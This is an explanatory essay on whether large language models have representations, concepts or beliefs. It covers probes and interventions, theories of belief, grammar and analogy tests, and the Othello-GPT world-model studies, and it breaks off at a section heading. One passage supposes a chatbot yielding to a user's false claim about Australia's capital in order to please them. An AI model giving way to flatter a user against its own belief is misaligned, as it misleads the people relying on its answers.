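# Whether large language models have representations, concepts or beliefs

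## What it means to say that a language model represents, has concepts or believes

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next piece is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs that have been further trained to answer questions and act as assistants. Engineers, psychologists and ordinary users say that a model "knows" a fact, "has the concept of" a number or "thinks" that a user is wrong, using words that people first applied to humans and animals. Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about whether such descriptions are ever true and what evidence would show it.

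Suppose a user types "What is the capital of Australia?" and the chatbot answers "Canberra". Someone who wanted to explain the answer in psychological terms could make any of these claims, which grow in strength:

- Some state inside the network represents Canberra.
- The model has the concept CAPITAL, which it can apply to Australia, Kenya or a country in a novel.
- The model believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

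A system might contain a state that stands for Canberra without having the general concept of a capital city. It might also have that concept but believe that Sydney is Australia's capital. Correctly answering "Canberra" when asked for the capital is only weak evidence that a system has the representation, the concept or the belief, since a program that stored just that question and its answer would give the same reply.

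### How an LLM produces an answer

An LLM works on tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token of the prompt into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that this list initially carries information only about its own token. The initial embedding of "capital" is therefore the same in a question about Australia as in one about an investment fund.

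The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates the list for a token with information from earlier tokens, drawing more on the relevant ones, and a small network then refines the result. After some layers, the numbers at "Australia" can reflect that the sentence calls for a capital. The numbers that the network computes at a layer for a particular input are called its activations, and they last only for that computation. The network's weights are the stored settings that determine how one layer's numbers turn into the next layer's. They hold whatever the network has learned and persist from one conversation to the next.

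From the last layer the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given all the tokens so far:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

Ideally, the network gives "Canberra" a high probability here and "Sydney" a lower one. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the longer text through the network again, until the answer is complete.

Training has two main stages, described in Millière and Buckner's survey *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026). In pretraining, developers feed the network a huge body of text and code, often trillions of words, and gradually adjust the weights to give the actual next token a higher probability. The result is a base model, which continues text well but does not reliably hold a conversation. Given the question about Australia, it may write a second quiz question. In posttraining, developers train the model further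 on examples of good replies, and then on people's rankings of its replies, to make helpful and honest ones more likely. The most advanced models are also trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

Researchers have to study a trained network to find out what mechanisms it has acquired. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a language model cannot represent or believe anything because it only predicts tokens. The inference fails because language models also undergo posttraining, and because the objective that shaped a network does not fully describe what the finished network does.

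### Cognitive ontology

Part of the difficulty lies in the mental categories themselves. *Cognitive Ontology* (Klein 2024) defines a cognitive ontology as the set of entities that a theory in the behavioural and cognitive sciences presupposes. These usually include belief, concept and memory, much as chemistry presupposes atoms and bonds, and evolutionary biology presupposes species and selection. The disputes over LLMs mostly concern ontology in this sense, though data scientists also use the word for a standardised vocabulary, and some philosophers use it for very abstract proposals, such as that the mind consists of processes and not of states.

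Klein traces the current use of the term to a 2005 paper by Cathy Price and Karl Friston on brain imaging. Traditional psychology treats naming a picture, telling braille patterns apart and deciding whether two words rhyme as distinct processes, yet they activate the same brain regions. What should be a single process can also involve activity in quite different regions. Some researchers concluded that psychology is to a future science of the mind what alchemy was to chemistry, and they proposed rebuilding the list of mental categories from brain data. Others wanted to keep the categories that researchers can reliably tell apart with imaging and revise the rest. Many philosophers reject the assumption behind both proposals, that mental categories should match brain regions one to one.

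The dispute extends to categories that look quite secure. Piai, Madan and Francken (2025), in *Language and/or memory*, ask whether retrieving a word and retrieving a memory are separate abilities. They cite a study of three people with long-standing amnesia after damage to the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory. Standard tests had found no language deficit in them, but they named fewer pictures correctly than a comparison group of ten healthy people. Krickel and Goddu write in *Cognitive ontology in terms of cognitive homology* that scientists and philosophers now broadly agree that categories such as attention, memory and perception need revision, because they come from armchair introspection and centre on humans.

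If the list of categories is doubtful even for humans, it may not fit a network trained on text. Charles Rathkopf, who works on AI, neuroscience and philosophy at Forschungszentrum Jülich, has argued this with Raphaël Millière. They think researchers have to start with human abilities, because those are the ones they know, but should use them only as a template for the search. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) borrow the philosopher Ali Boyle's term "investigative kinds" for categories used this way. As researchers learn how LLMs work, they revise the categories and use the revised ones to guide the next experiments. This could eventually produce a new cognitive ontology, or set of mental categories, made for machines. Each human category might apply to LLMs as it stands, apply after some revision, or not apply at all, and the answer may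 differ between "concept" and "belief".

### Representation

A mental representation is a part of a cognitive system that stands for something, often something outside the system. *Mental Representation* (Martínez, 2025) gives the standard terms: a representation's content is what it is about, and its vehicle is the physical item that carries the content. In a brain, the vehicle might be the activity of a group of neurons; in an LLM, the usual candidates are patterns of activation. Philosophers call a content propositional if it is a whole claim, such as *that Canberra is the capital of Australia*. Other contents, such as the city of Canberra or the property of being a capital, can be parts of a claim but are not claims themselves.

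A representation must be able to be wrong, and simple theories have trouble allowing for this. Martínez illustrates the problem with a toy theory, held by nobody, on which a state represents whatever causes it. Suppose a red wall and a white wall under a hidden red lamp both cause the same state. On the toy theory, the state means "a red wall, or a white wall under a red lamp", so it is correct both times. Similarly, if a pattern of activation usually occurs when a text is about Canberra but sometimes when it is about Melbourne, which housed Australia's parliament until 1927, the pattern would mean "Canberra or Melbourne" and never be wrong. Most current theories therefore use the idea of function. On these theories, a state represents what evolution or learning selected it to track, and it misrepresents when something else causes it.

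In the fuller sense of the word, a representation is an internal state that is about something, guides behaviour because of what it is about, and can be wrong. Machine-learning engineers often use the word more loosely, for any pattern of activation that correlates with some feature of the input. An engineer and a philosopher can therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a model "represents" Canberra.

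### Probes and interventions

To look for representations in an LLM, researchers mostly combine two methods. A probe is a small classifier that they train to read some property off a network's activations, with no access to the text that produced them. Millière and Buckner work through a grammatical example. Given "The keys to the cabinet", a model should continue with "are", because the subject "keys" is plural, even though the nearest noun is singular. The hypothesis is that somewhere inside, the model represents the number of the subject. Researchers collect the activations at one layer for many sentences, label each sentence singular or plural, and train the probe to predict the label. In the simplest design the probe computes

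p = σ(w·a + b)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of learned numbers of the same length, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The output *p* is the probe's estimate of the probability that the subject is plural. If the probe does well on sentences that were not in its training data, the activations carry information about grammatical number.

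They may carry it idly, though. A large network contains many patterns that a classifier can pick up and that make no difference to the output, which is why researchers add an intervention: they change the activations on purpose and watch whether the behaviour changes as predicted. One way is to remove whatever the probe was reading, by replacing *a* with

a′ = a − (w·a / w·w) w

After this step the weighted sum w·a′ is zero for every sentence, so this probe can no longer tell singular from plural. If the model now makes new agreement mistakes but keeps its other abilities, it was using the erased information. Millière and Buckner cite a 2022 study in which Karim Lasri and colleagues erased number information from a model's activations and found that its verb agreement got worse.

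An intervention can also help to explain an error. Suppose the model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, and a probe decodes "plural" from its activations. If researchers shift the activations towards "singular", changing nothing else, and the model then writes the correct verb, the mistake probably arose from a false internal state. This interpretation still depends on a theory of what the state is supposed to track, and neither a probe nor an intervention can provide that theory.

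In the Canberra case, researchers could train a probe to read off which city a question points to, then shift the activations towards Sydney and see which answers change.

### Concepts

When someone thinks that birds fly, they combine a concept of birds with a concept of flying, and they can use each again in other thoughts. In *Concepts*, Shea (2024) defines concepts as recombinable elements of deliberate conscious thought. This definition would be hard to apply to LLMs because it requires consciousness. But according to Shea's entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, many theorists require a concept to be a representation of a type that can figure in cognition, and add conscious deliberation only for creatures that can deliberate.

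Many accounts of concepts also require that a thinker can recombine them freely. The usual version of this requirement is the philosopher Gareth Evans's generality constraint, under which a thinker who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G must also be able to think that *a* is G and that *b* is F. A model that can process "Canberra is a capital" and "Sydney is a port" should, if it has these concepts, also be able to process "Sydney is a capital" and "Canberra is a port". The last two sentences are false, but the constraint still applies to them because a thinker must be able to think false thoughts too, for instance to reject them.

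Shea distinguishes a concept from the information a thinker stores with it, which he calls conceptions. For example, the fact that Paris is the capital of France belongs to someone's conceptions of Paris, but it does not help make their concept a concept of Paris. With the concept CAPITAL, a person may store a definition (the seat of a country's government), some examples, and a picture of a typical capital as the country's largest city. Canberra fits the definition but is not Australia's largest city. People draw on different pieces of this information on different occasions, and they can have a concept of something while being badly wrong about it. A chatbot may therefore have the concept CAPITAL even if it names the wrong capital for some country. Reciting two hundred capitals correctly does not show that it can use the concept in any other way.

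### Belief and credence

To believe something is to take it to be true. Belief is one of the propositional attitudes, which are mental states directed at a claim. A person can have other attitudes toward the same claim, such as hoping that it will rain, doubting it, or supposing it for the sake of argument. The difference matters when a chatbot writes fiction. A chatbot that writes "Sydney is the capital" in an alternative history of Australia gives no sign of believing it.

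On the most common view, belief differs from other attitudes in its causal role. The entry on belief in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science divides this role into what produces a belief, what the belief does inside the mind and what actions it leads to. A person typically comes to believe that Canberra is Australia's capital through evidence, such as an atlas or a teacher. The belief then serves as a premise in reasoning, so someone who also believes that the French embassy is in the capital will conclude that the embassy is in Canberra. If they want to visit the embassy, the belief leads them to go to Canberra rather than Sydney.

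Psychologists and philosophers call a belief occurrent while a person is thinking about it and standing the rest of the time. At any moment, most of a person's beliefs are standing. The distinction roughly carries over to LLMs. When nobody is asking about Australia, the model has no activations about it, so a standing belief about Australia's capital would have to be in the weights, or in the model's tendency to produce certain activations and answers.

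Belief also comes in degrees, called credences, which are written as numbers from 0 (certainty that a claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). An LLM also outputs numbers between 0 and 1, but these are probabilities of tokens. If a model asked for Australia's capital gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.8 as its next token, much of the remaining 0.2 may go to "The", which can begin the same answer, "The capital is Canberra". Inferring a credence in a claim from the probability of a string therefore takes a further argument. Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street, whose work Millière and Buckner discuss, doubt that anyone has a good argument for this inference.

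### Three accounts of what believing is

*Representationalism* holds that to believe something is to have an internal state with that content and the right causal role. In the best-known version, Jerry Fodor's language of thought, the state is structured like a sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman whose beliefs about who is taller than whom are made up of inner symbols such as DAVE, CATHY and TALLER. The symbols and their arrangement determine what each belief means. A representationalist would treat the chatbot's answer as at most a reason to examine its internal states. The relevant evidence would be a state with the content *Canberra is the capital of Australia*, or parts that combine to give that content, which drives both the answer to the quiz question and the replies to other questions where the fact matters. If researchers altered that state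 and the model began directing diplomats to Sydney, the case for belief would be much stronger.

On *dispositionalism*, believing that Canberra is the capital of Australia is being disposed to act, speak and reason as if it were. Gilbert Ryle held a view of this kind, and Eric Schwitzgebel defends one now. Dispositionalists usually compare belief to personality traits such as extraversion, which consists in a pattern of talking readily to strangers, enjoying parties and so on, rather than in a single inner item. To decide whether a chatbot has the belief, a dispositionalist would observe its behaviour in varied circumstances. They might check whether it answers correctly when the question is in Spanish or reversed ("Which country has Canberra as its capital?"), corrects a user who writes that Sydney is the capital, and books the right flight for someone with an appointment at Parliament House.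 A few lapses are compatible with believing, as they are in people, though how many is too many is a matter of degree. Some versions of the view also include dispositions to conscious experience, which these checks could not establish.

According to *interpretationism*, a system as a whole believes and desires whatever an interpreter would ascribe to it in the best overall account of its behaviour, one that both predicts and makes sense of what it does. The view comes mainly from Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. We can predict a system's behaviour from physics, from its design, or from the beliefs and desires it ought to have if it is rational. Dennett calls the third method the intentional stance. The web guide *Agents and Philosophy* applies it to a thermostat that "wants" the room at a set temperature and to an LLM that "believes" that Paris is the capital of France. Because beliefs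 and desires produce behaviour only together, an interpreter must ascribe them together. Suppose a user insists that the capital of Australia is Sydney and the chatbot gives way. Perhaps it now believes the user, or perhaps it still believes the capital is Canberra and wants to please. If the second account is right, it should say "Canberra" again once the user asks for a frank answer and has nothing at stake. An interpretationist would count the success of such predictions as evidence. Some philosophers think this standard is too easy to meet. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, argues that it ascribes mental states to artificial systems that lack them.

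In practice the accounts overlap, and Goldstein and Levinstein observe that nearly every theory of belief appeals to some mixture of inner representations and dispositions to act. The accounts lead to different conclusions in unusual cases, and LLMs may well be one. If researchers found separate mechanisms behind the quiz answer, the flight booking and the reply in Spanish, with no common state that represented where the capital is, a dispositionalist could still ascribe the belief. A representationalist of Fodor's kind would have to say that the model only behaves like a believer.

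### What the verdict on an attribution can be

"The model believes that Canberra is the capital" might be *literally true*, in the same sense as when it is said of a geography teacher. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends a modest view of this kind. On this view, people's ordinary habit of ascribing metaphysically undemanding mental states to LLMs, such as knowledge, belief and desire, gives some reason to accept those ascriptions, though later evidence can defeat it. The paper recommends more caution about consciousness. Rathkopf (2026) argues in *How Should We Talk about the Mental States of AI Models?* that a literally true description may still mislead.

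The claim that a model believes something might be *true in a revised sense*. David Chalmers has proposed that researchers look in AI systems for "generalized propositional attitudes", states that resemble human belief and desire in some respects but lack some of their other features. Someone who said in this sense that a model believes something would be stating a fact about the model without claiming that its state has every feature of human belief.

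Saying that a language model believes something might be a *useful fiction*. When drivers say that the satnav thinks they are still on the motorway, everybody understands what has gone wrong. On a fictionalist view, talk of what a chatbot believes works in the same way. It makes conversation easier without committing anyone to the view that the belief exists.

The claim that a language model believes something might also be *false*. Many sceptics hold that ascribing beliefs to an LLM is a category mistake, a projection of human traits onto a text generator. Eliminativists about belief also consider the claim false, because they think that nobody has beliefs, including people. Someone can be cautious about the word "believes" without thinking the claim is false. Shanahan (2023), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, considers it natural to say that a chatbot "believes" or "knows" things,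 but warns that such systems differ so much from human speakers that nobody should expect them to behave like people.

Someone can accept one claim about Canberra and reject another, for example by holding that the model literally represents the city but believes nothing about it. Goldstein and Levinstein also mention, but set aside, the possibility that LLMs are so unlike familiar minds that there is no fact about whether existing concepts apply to them, in which case it would be sensible to design new ones.

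## Grammar and analogy tests, and what failing them shows

Researchers now give LLMs many of the tasks that psychologists use to find out what people can do. A low score is hard to interpret because the model may lack the ability being tested, or something else about the test may have caused it to fail.

Linguists and psychologists describe the problem using a distinction between performance and competence that goes back to Noam Chomsky. In the version that Millière and Rathkopf apply to machines, performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches the standard of success on a task, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite competence because of panic in the exam. Millière and Rathkopf complain that LLM researchers watch for good scores that don't reflect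 competence but rarely consider that a competent system might score badly. They base their case on disputes over grammar, nested sentences and analogies.

### Two ways to test grammar

"Every child has studied" is good English and "every child have studied" is not. The obvious way to test whether a model knows this is to ask. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, showed models both sentences and told them to reply "1" or "2" for the better one. They also used a method that involves no question. For a model of the GPT type, it consists in feeding in each sentence separately and multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

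P(sentence) = P(token₁) × P(token₂ | token₁) × … × P(tokenₙ | token₁, …, tokenₙ₋₁)

A grammar test compares the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences, one grammatical and one not. The model passes if the grammatical sentence is more probable. The sentences are the same length and differ in a single word, so little besides grammar can explain a difference in probability. Hu and Levy tested six models on 735 pairs, and comparing probabilities nearly always gave better scores than asking the models to judge the sentences.

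Millière and Rathkopf credit the "every child" prompts to a follow-up with a slightly different question. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, wanted to know whether asking puts weaker models at a greater disadvantage. They tested 13 base models with between 1 and 70 billion weights and measured the gap between the methods as

gap = log(d / (1 − d)) − log(m / (1 − m))

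where *d* is a model's accuracy when researchers compare probabilities and *m* its accuracy when they ask. A model that scored 90% and 60% would have a gap of about 1.8. The gap tended to shrink as models got larger. For grammar the statistical evidence is thin (p = 0.046), and two of the five model families stayed near chance at every size when asked. The pattern was clearer when the models had to predict the last word of a passage. This case is also the easiest to interpret, because the probability that a model gives to a word simply is its prediction. If the model does worse when asked which word comes next, the question must be causing the trouble.

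Hu and Frank argue that comparing probabilities is a purer test of grammar than asking for a verdict on a sentence, and not just a more lenient one. They use an example from arithmetic. Larger numbers make the arithmetic itself harder, whereas putting a sum in a story adds a reading task, so removing the story gives a purer test of arithmetic. Judging a sentence is likewise a separate skill from following the grammar, and young children speak grammatically long before they can explain a rule.

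Hu and Levy suggest that an LLM's competence lies in the probabilities it assigns to strings, and its performance in what it does when prompted. The linguist Roni Katzir thinks this distinction does not apply to LLMs. Katzir argues that a person who misreads a sentence can recover with more time, but more time does not help an LLM, so its mistakes show a lack of competence. This argument fits models that answer at once, but not models that write out intermediate steps, which often get a problem right when they are allowed more steps.

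### Nested sentences

"The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red" has one subject and verb (*man*, *holds*) inside another (*keys*, *are*). Many linguists regard the ability to handle such nesting as a hallmark of human language. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, tested four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019, by comparing the probabilities of the right and wrong verb forms. When the sentence began "The keys that the man", the models almost always gave "holds" a higher probability than "hold". But when three more words put the singular noun between two plural ones, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets", the models gave the wrong form of the inner verb the higher probability more than half the time. People find the inner verb harder too, but they stayed above chance in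 an earlier study from the same group, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020).

Lakretz and colleagues had compared probabilities, so the difficulty of answering a question about grammar cannot explain this failure. Andrew Lampinen pointed to a different mismatch, reported by Millière and Rathkopf. The human participants had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models saw the test sentences with no preparation. When Lampinen put a few worked examples into the prompt, language models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen. In his survey *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), Millière adds that people may also need some practice before they can manage the hardest cases.

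The examples may have taught the models the construction instead of revealing that they already had it, since LLMs do learn patterns from their prompts. But a handful of sentences contains very little information about how English verbs agree with their subjects, so a model with no grasp of agreement could hardly have learned it from them. The human participants were also trained, so the same doubt applies to their scores.

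### Letter strings in a shuffled alphabet

If *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, what should *i j k l* change to? Most people say *i j k m*. Douglas Hofstadter invented these puzzles to study analogy. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave a large set of them to GPT-3 and to 57 students. Some added a complication, such as reversing the target string or doubling each of its letters. GPT-3's odds of answering correctly were about 1.8 times those of the students, and the types of problem that were harder for the students also tended to be harder for GPT-3 (a correlation of 0.7). The paper concludes that such models may already be able to reason by analogy without training on the task.

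But GPT-3 had seen the alphabet many times in training. In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) therefore moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters to new places and printed the new alphabet above each puzzle. In an alphabet that begins *a u c d e*, for example, *a u c d* changes to *a u c e*. They also made two alphabets out of symbols. Across all alphabets, people recruited online got 75% of the simple puzzles right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models did worse when letters were moved and worse still with symbols.

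People and the models also made different kinds of mistakes. Someone who answers *i j k e* to the opening puzzle has followed a defensible rule, "replace the last letter with *e*". Of the wrong answers that Lewis and Mitchell examined, 39% of people's followed a rule of this kind, compared with 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's. *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024) found that children and adults could still solve the puzzles when they used Greek letters and symbols, while the LLMs tested could not.

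Webb and colleagues replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that problems with a shuffled alphabet require working out letters' positions in a list, and that LLMs are notoriously bad at counting. They tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Without code, GPT-4 did much worse than people. When it used code, its performance did not differ significantly from theirs (p = 0.50), although it attempted only 120 problems. Nobody had told it to use code for this purpose, and it did so only to look up letters' positions.

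The experiment could have isolated counting better. Webb and colleagues told the version without code to give only its answer, while the version with code usually reasoned at length first, so the reasoning may have helped as much as the code. Lewis and Mitchell had also found that GPT-4 could name the next letter in the new alphabets at least 99% of the time. Many of the puzzles require little more counting than that, although a model can still make a mistake in a longer problem on a step it gets right in isolation.

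Counting also does not obviously explain a result in Lewis and Mitchell's follow-up, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). It used another of Webb and colleagues' puzzles, a three-by-three grid of digits with the last cell missing. When Lewis and Mitchell put the gap in a random cell, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's went from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 correctly located the gap in nine out of nine trials. A defender might answer that the model can fill a gap in the last cell by simply continuing the text, and that returning to an earlier gap adds a difficulty unrelated to analogy. That may be right, but it needs its own experiment, because if a defender could name a new difficulty after every failure without testing it, no result would ever count against the model.

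### Auxiliary oversight

Millière and Rathkopf call it "auxiliary oversight" to assume that a model that fails a test of some competence must lack it. They describe three kinds of auxiliary factor that can cause such a failure.

*Auxiliary task demands* are things a test requires that are not part of the competence it is meant to measure, such as explicitly judging a sentence, or counting in a test of analogy. A task that is trivial for a person may be hard for a model. For instance, people can look back at a printed alphabet and may not notice that they are keeping track of positions.

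*Test-time computational bottlenecks* are limits on how much computing a model does before it answers. An LLM that replies immediately sends the text through a fixed number of layers, and theorists have proved that it cannot solve many problems with long chains of steps that way. Writing out intermediate steps gives the network another pass for each token. Millière and Rathkopf also describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing without writing anything. It had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and then needed larger jars because the ___ were too big. With the same weights and question, the model favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks" after more.

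*Mechanistic interference* occurs when a network has a mechanism that would solve a problem but another process spoils the result. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied small networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, where 9 + 5 is 2. They found that a network could develop a general method and still get new sums wrong because answers it had memorised in training interfered. Its accuracy improved once further training had removed those answers.

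Millière and Rathkopf count the cause of a failure as auxiliary only if it lies outside the parts of the system that explain its successes. This is a good criterion, but it does not automatically favour the model. GPT-4's scores on letter puzzles in the normal alphabet are compatible with two explanations. GPT-4 may use a general operation, "take the next item in the given order", and a separate process to find the order. If only that process breaks down in a shuffled alphabet, the failure is auxiliary. Or GPT-4 may rely on having learned that *m* follows *l*. In that case, the same learning explains both its success with the normal alphabet and its failure with the shuffled one, and its competence was narrower than it seemed.

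Millière and Rathkopf therefore want researchers to look inside the models. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) does this for letter strings in two small models. It copies activations from a prompt in which the last letter moves forward into a prompt in which the first letter moves back, and measures how far the answer shifts. This method can locate the parts of the network that carry the rule. The paper uses the ordinary alphabet, and the same experiment with a shuffled alphabet would be more relevant to the dispute.

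### Mechanistic chauvinism

People may also deny that a model is competent even when it performs as well as humans do. Millière and Rathkopf use "mechanistic chauvinism" for the tendency to treat any substantial difference between a model's method and the human one as a sign that the model's solution is not general. They consider this a mistake because, on their view, competence depends on how general and flexible the procedure is. A network that had learned a general procedure for addition would be competent at it even if no human adds that way, whereas one that had memorised a huge table of sums would not, since it could not work out any sum missing from the table.

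They anticipate the objection that human cognition may be the only available standard of comparison, since humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and LLMs learn from text that humans wrote. They reply that human abilities can serve as Boyle's investigative kinds, which guide what researchers look for first without dictating what every system must have. Hodel and West's *Response* (2023), which tried shuffled alphabets on GPT-3 before Lewis and Mitchell did, makes a similarly limited use of people. It tested them to confirm that the puzzles were sound, and did not treat the human score as evidence for or against GPT-3's ability to reason.

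Millière and Rathkopf add that whether an LLM has some competence should be an empirical question. If memory were defined in terms of neurons, we could conclude without any experiment that no computer has it. They therefore set physical implementation aside and describe competences at the level of algorithms, the procedures a system uses to turn input into output.

### When a different mechanism is a different capacity

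This reply leaves a difficulty, because the chauvinist's complaint is often about algorithms too. If different algorithms can realise the same competence, something more general than the algorithm must determine which competence it is. For addition, the obvious candidate is the result. Two procedures that give the correct sum for any pair of numbers are both ways of adding, even if they differ in speed and in the errors they typically make. The memorised table gives correct answers only for the sums it contains, so it is better described as a different capacity, recall. Testing a system under changed conditions can distinguish adding from recall, which is why shuffling the alphabet was sensible.

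Unlike 58 + 67, a letter puzzle has no answer fixed by mathematics or anything comparable. Webb and colleagues used their own intuitions to decide which answers to count as correct, and Lewis and Mitchell adopted their scoring. A system that consistently answered *i j k e* would fail only because people prefer another rule. Human judgement is part of the standard, so researchers cannot treat it as a starting point to discard later. "LLMs can add, in their own way" is therefore easier to defend than "LLMs reason by analogy, in their own way", at least until someone states what good analogies have in common apart from appealing to people.

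Krickel and Goddu sort capacities differently, using an idea from biology. They propose that two species have the same cognitive capacity when the capacity is homologous, as a bat's wing and a human arm are versions of one inherited forelimb. On their account, traits are the same when they share a "character identity mechanism", a developmental mechanism with a recognisable structure, which the trait cannot develop without and which evolution has tended to conserve. They discuss whether birdsong and human syntax are one capacity. Young birds and human infants both need to hear adults early in life, and both go through a period of practice, such as babbling in infants. Some of the neurons involved are also alike. Krickel and Goddu think much more research is needed to show whether one mechanism underlies both.

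Krickel and Goddu do not discuss machines. Taken literally, their test would rule out any capacity shared by humans and LLMs, because the two have no common ancestor, and no experiment on a model could change that. Extending the test to LLMs would require specifying what replaces descent and development. This looks feasible for comparisons among LLMs, since developers often build new models from the weights of older ones, and researchers could check whether the same kind of training produces the same mechanism in each. It is harder for comparisons with humans, because LLMs inherit only text from us, and text is the material they learn from, while the proposal requires the learning mechanisms themselves to match. A babbling infant and a network being trained to predict tokens both need exposure to language, but it is hard to see what else they share.

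Bird and insect wings evolved separately, so they are not homologous, but both count as wings if we classify them by their function, flight. Millière and Rathkopf classify competences by function too, which is useful for predicting which problems a model will solve. Classifying them by homology would be more useful for predicting how an ability develops or which other abilities come with it. An LLM may differ from people in both respects even where its scores are the same.

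### The same tests and newer models

These scores come from models released between 2019 and early 2024, and most of the failures had a remedy by then. Larger models lost less accuracy when researchers asked them about grammar instead of measuring the probabilities they assigned to words, a few examples were enough for nested sentences, and GPT-4 could handle shuffled alphabets with the help of code. Lewis and Mitchell report no remedy for the digit grid with a moved gap, and two later versions of GPT-4 were no more accurate on the grids than the one whose scores they give. Leading models now reason at length before answering and can run code, so there is little reason to expect them to fail on grammar, nested sentences or shuffled alphabets as earlier models did. This is an inference from the remedies, however, and there is little direct evidence from these tests. For grammar, outsiders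 often cannot compare a model's answers with its probabilities, because developers may not release the probabilities. Hu and Levy noted in 2023 that OpenAI had stopped giving researchers access to arbitrary token probabilities from one of its models.

Small models still have some trouble with letter strings. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* tested Qwen 3-4B and a model from Google's Gemma family on puzzles that used the alphabet in its normal order. After two worked examples, both could largely solve puzzles in which the last letter moves one step forward. They did worse when the first letter had to move one step back. Gemma got the changed letter right only 23.6% of the time, though it always copied the unchanged last letter correctly.

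Large reasoning models scored between 83% and 91% on other kinds of analogy questions in *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), higher than on deduction. But accuracy alone can overstate or understate a model's abstract reasoning. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) examined the rules behind models' answers to abstract puzzles as well as the answers. When the puzzles were in text form, accuracy could make the models' reasoning look better than it was. Accuracy dropped sharply with images, but many of the models' rules still captured the intended idea, and the models went wrong in applying them.

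## A model of a board game, and what makes a state a representation

Test scores alone cannot show what happens inside a model, and it is hard to say what the internal states of an LLM trained on much of the internet should match. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) studied a simpler case by training a small network, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The moves determine the exact position on the board, so researchers can compare the network's activations with the board square by square.

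### Learning Othello from lists of moves

Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour several times in a game, so who played on a square does not determine who holds it now.

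Othello-GPT has the design of an early LLM, with eight layers, but it has a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. Nothing in its input indicates that there is a board, that C4 is next to B4 or that discs have colours. Li and colleagues trained one version on championship games and another on 20 million games in which a program had chosen legal moves at random. The only training task for both versions was to predict the next move in a game.

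The network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time after training on the random games, 5.17% after training on championship games, and 93.29% before any training. Othello has far too many possible games for a network to memorise them all. As a further check, Li and colleagues removed from the training data every game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. The network's top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

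### Reading the board from the activations

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations. Linear probes, which only compute weighted sums of the activations, misclassified more than 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than the 27% to 29% they misclassified on an untrained network. A probe with an extra layer of its own misclassified only 1.7% at the network's seventh layer, compared with about 26% on the untrained network.

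Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a more powerful probe might learn the rules of Othello during its own training and work out the board from activations that preserve only the list of moves. The result for the untrained network makes this less likely, because even random weights pass on some information about the moves, and the probe could not reconstruct the board from it.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then showed that a linear probe is enough if it is trained on the right labels. When they trained it to distinguish the discs of the player about to move ("mine") from those of the opponent ("yours"), its accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%. To see why, suppose that one number in the activations is +1 when the player to move owns the disc on E6 and −1 when the opponent does. That makes +1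 mean a black disc on Black's turn and a white disc on White's. A linear probe gives this number the same weight on every turn, so it can recover the disc's owner from the number but not the disc's colour. The more powerful probe could recover the colour too, by combining the number with information about whose turn it was.

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, explain why ownership is the more natural code. The network predicts moves for Black and White alternately, and the legal moves depend only on which discs belong to the player to move. A network that encodes ownership can therefore use the same rules for both sides. The categories "black" and "white" were investigative kinds in Millière and Rathkopf's sense, human categories that guided the first search and that researchers later revised. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the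 Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they learned very similar features of the board, so the finding is not limited to one network.

### Flipping a square

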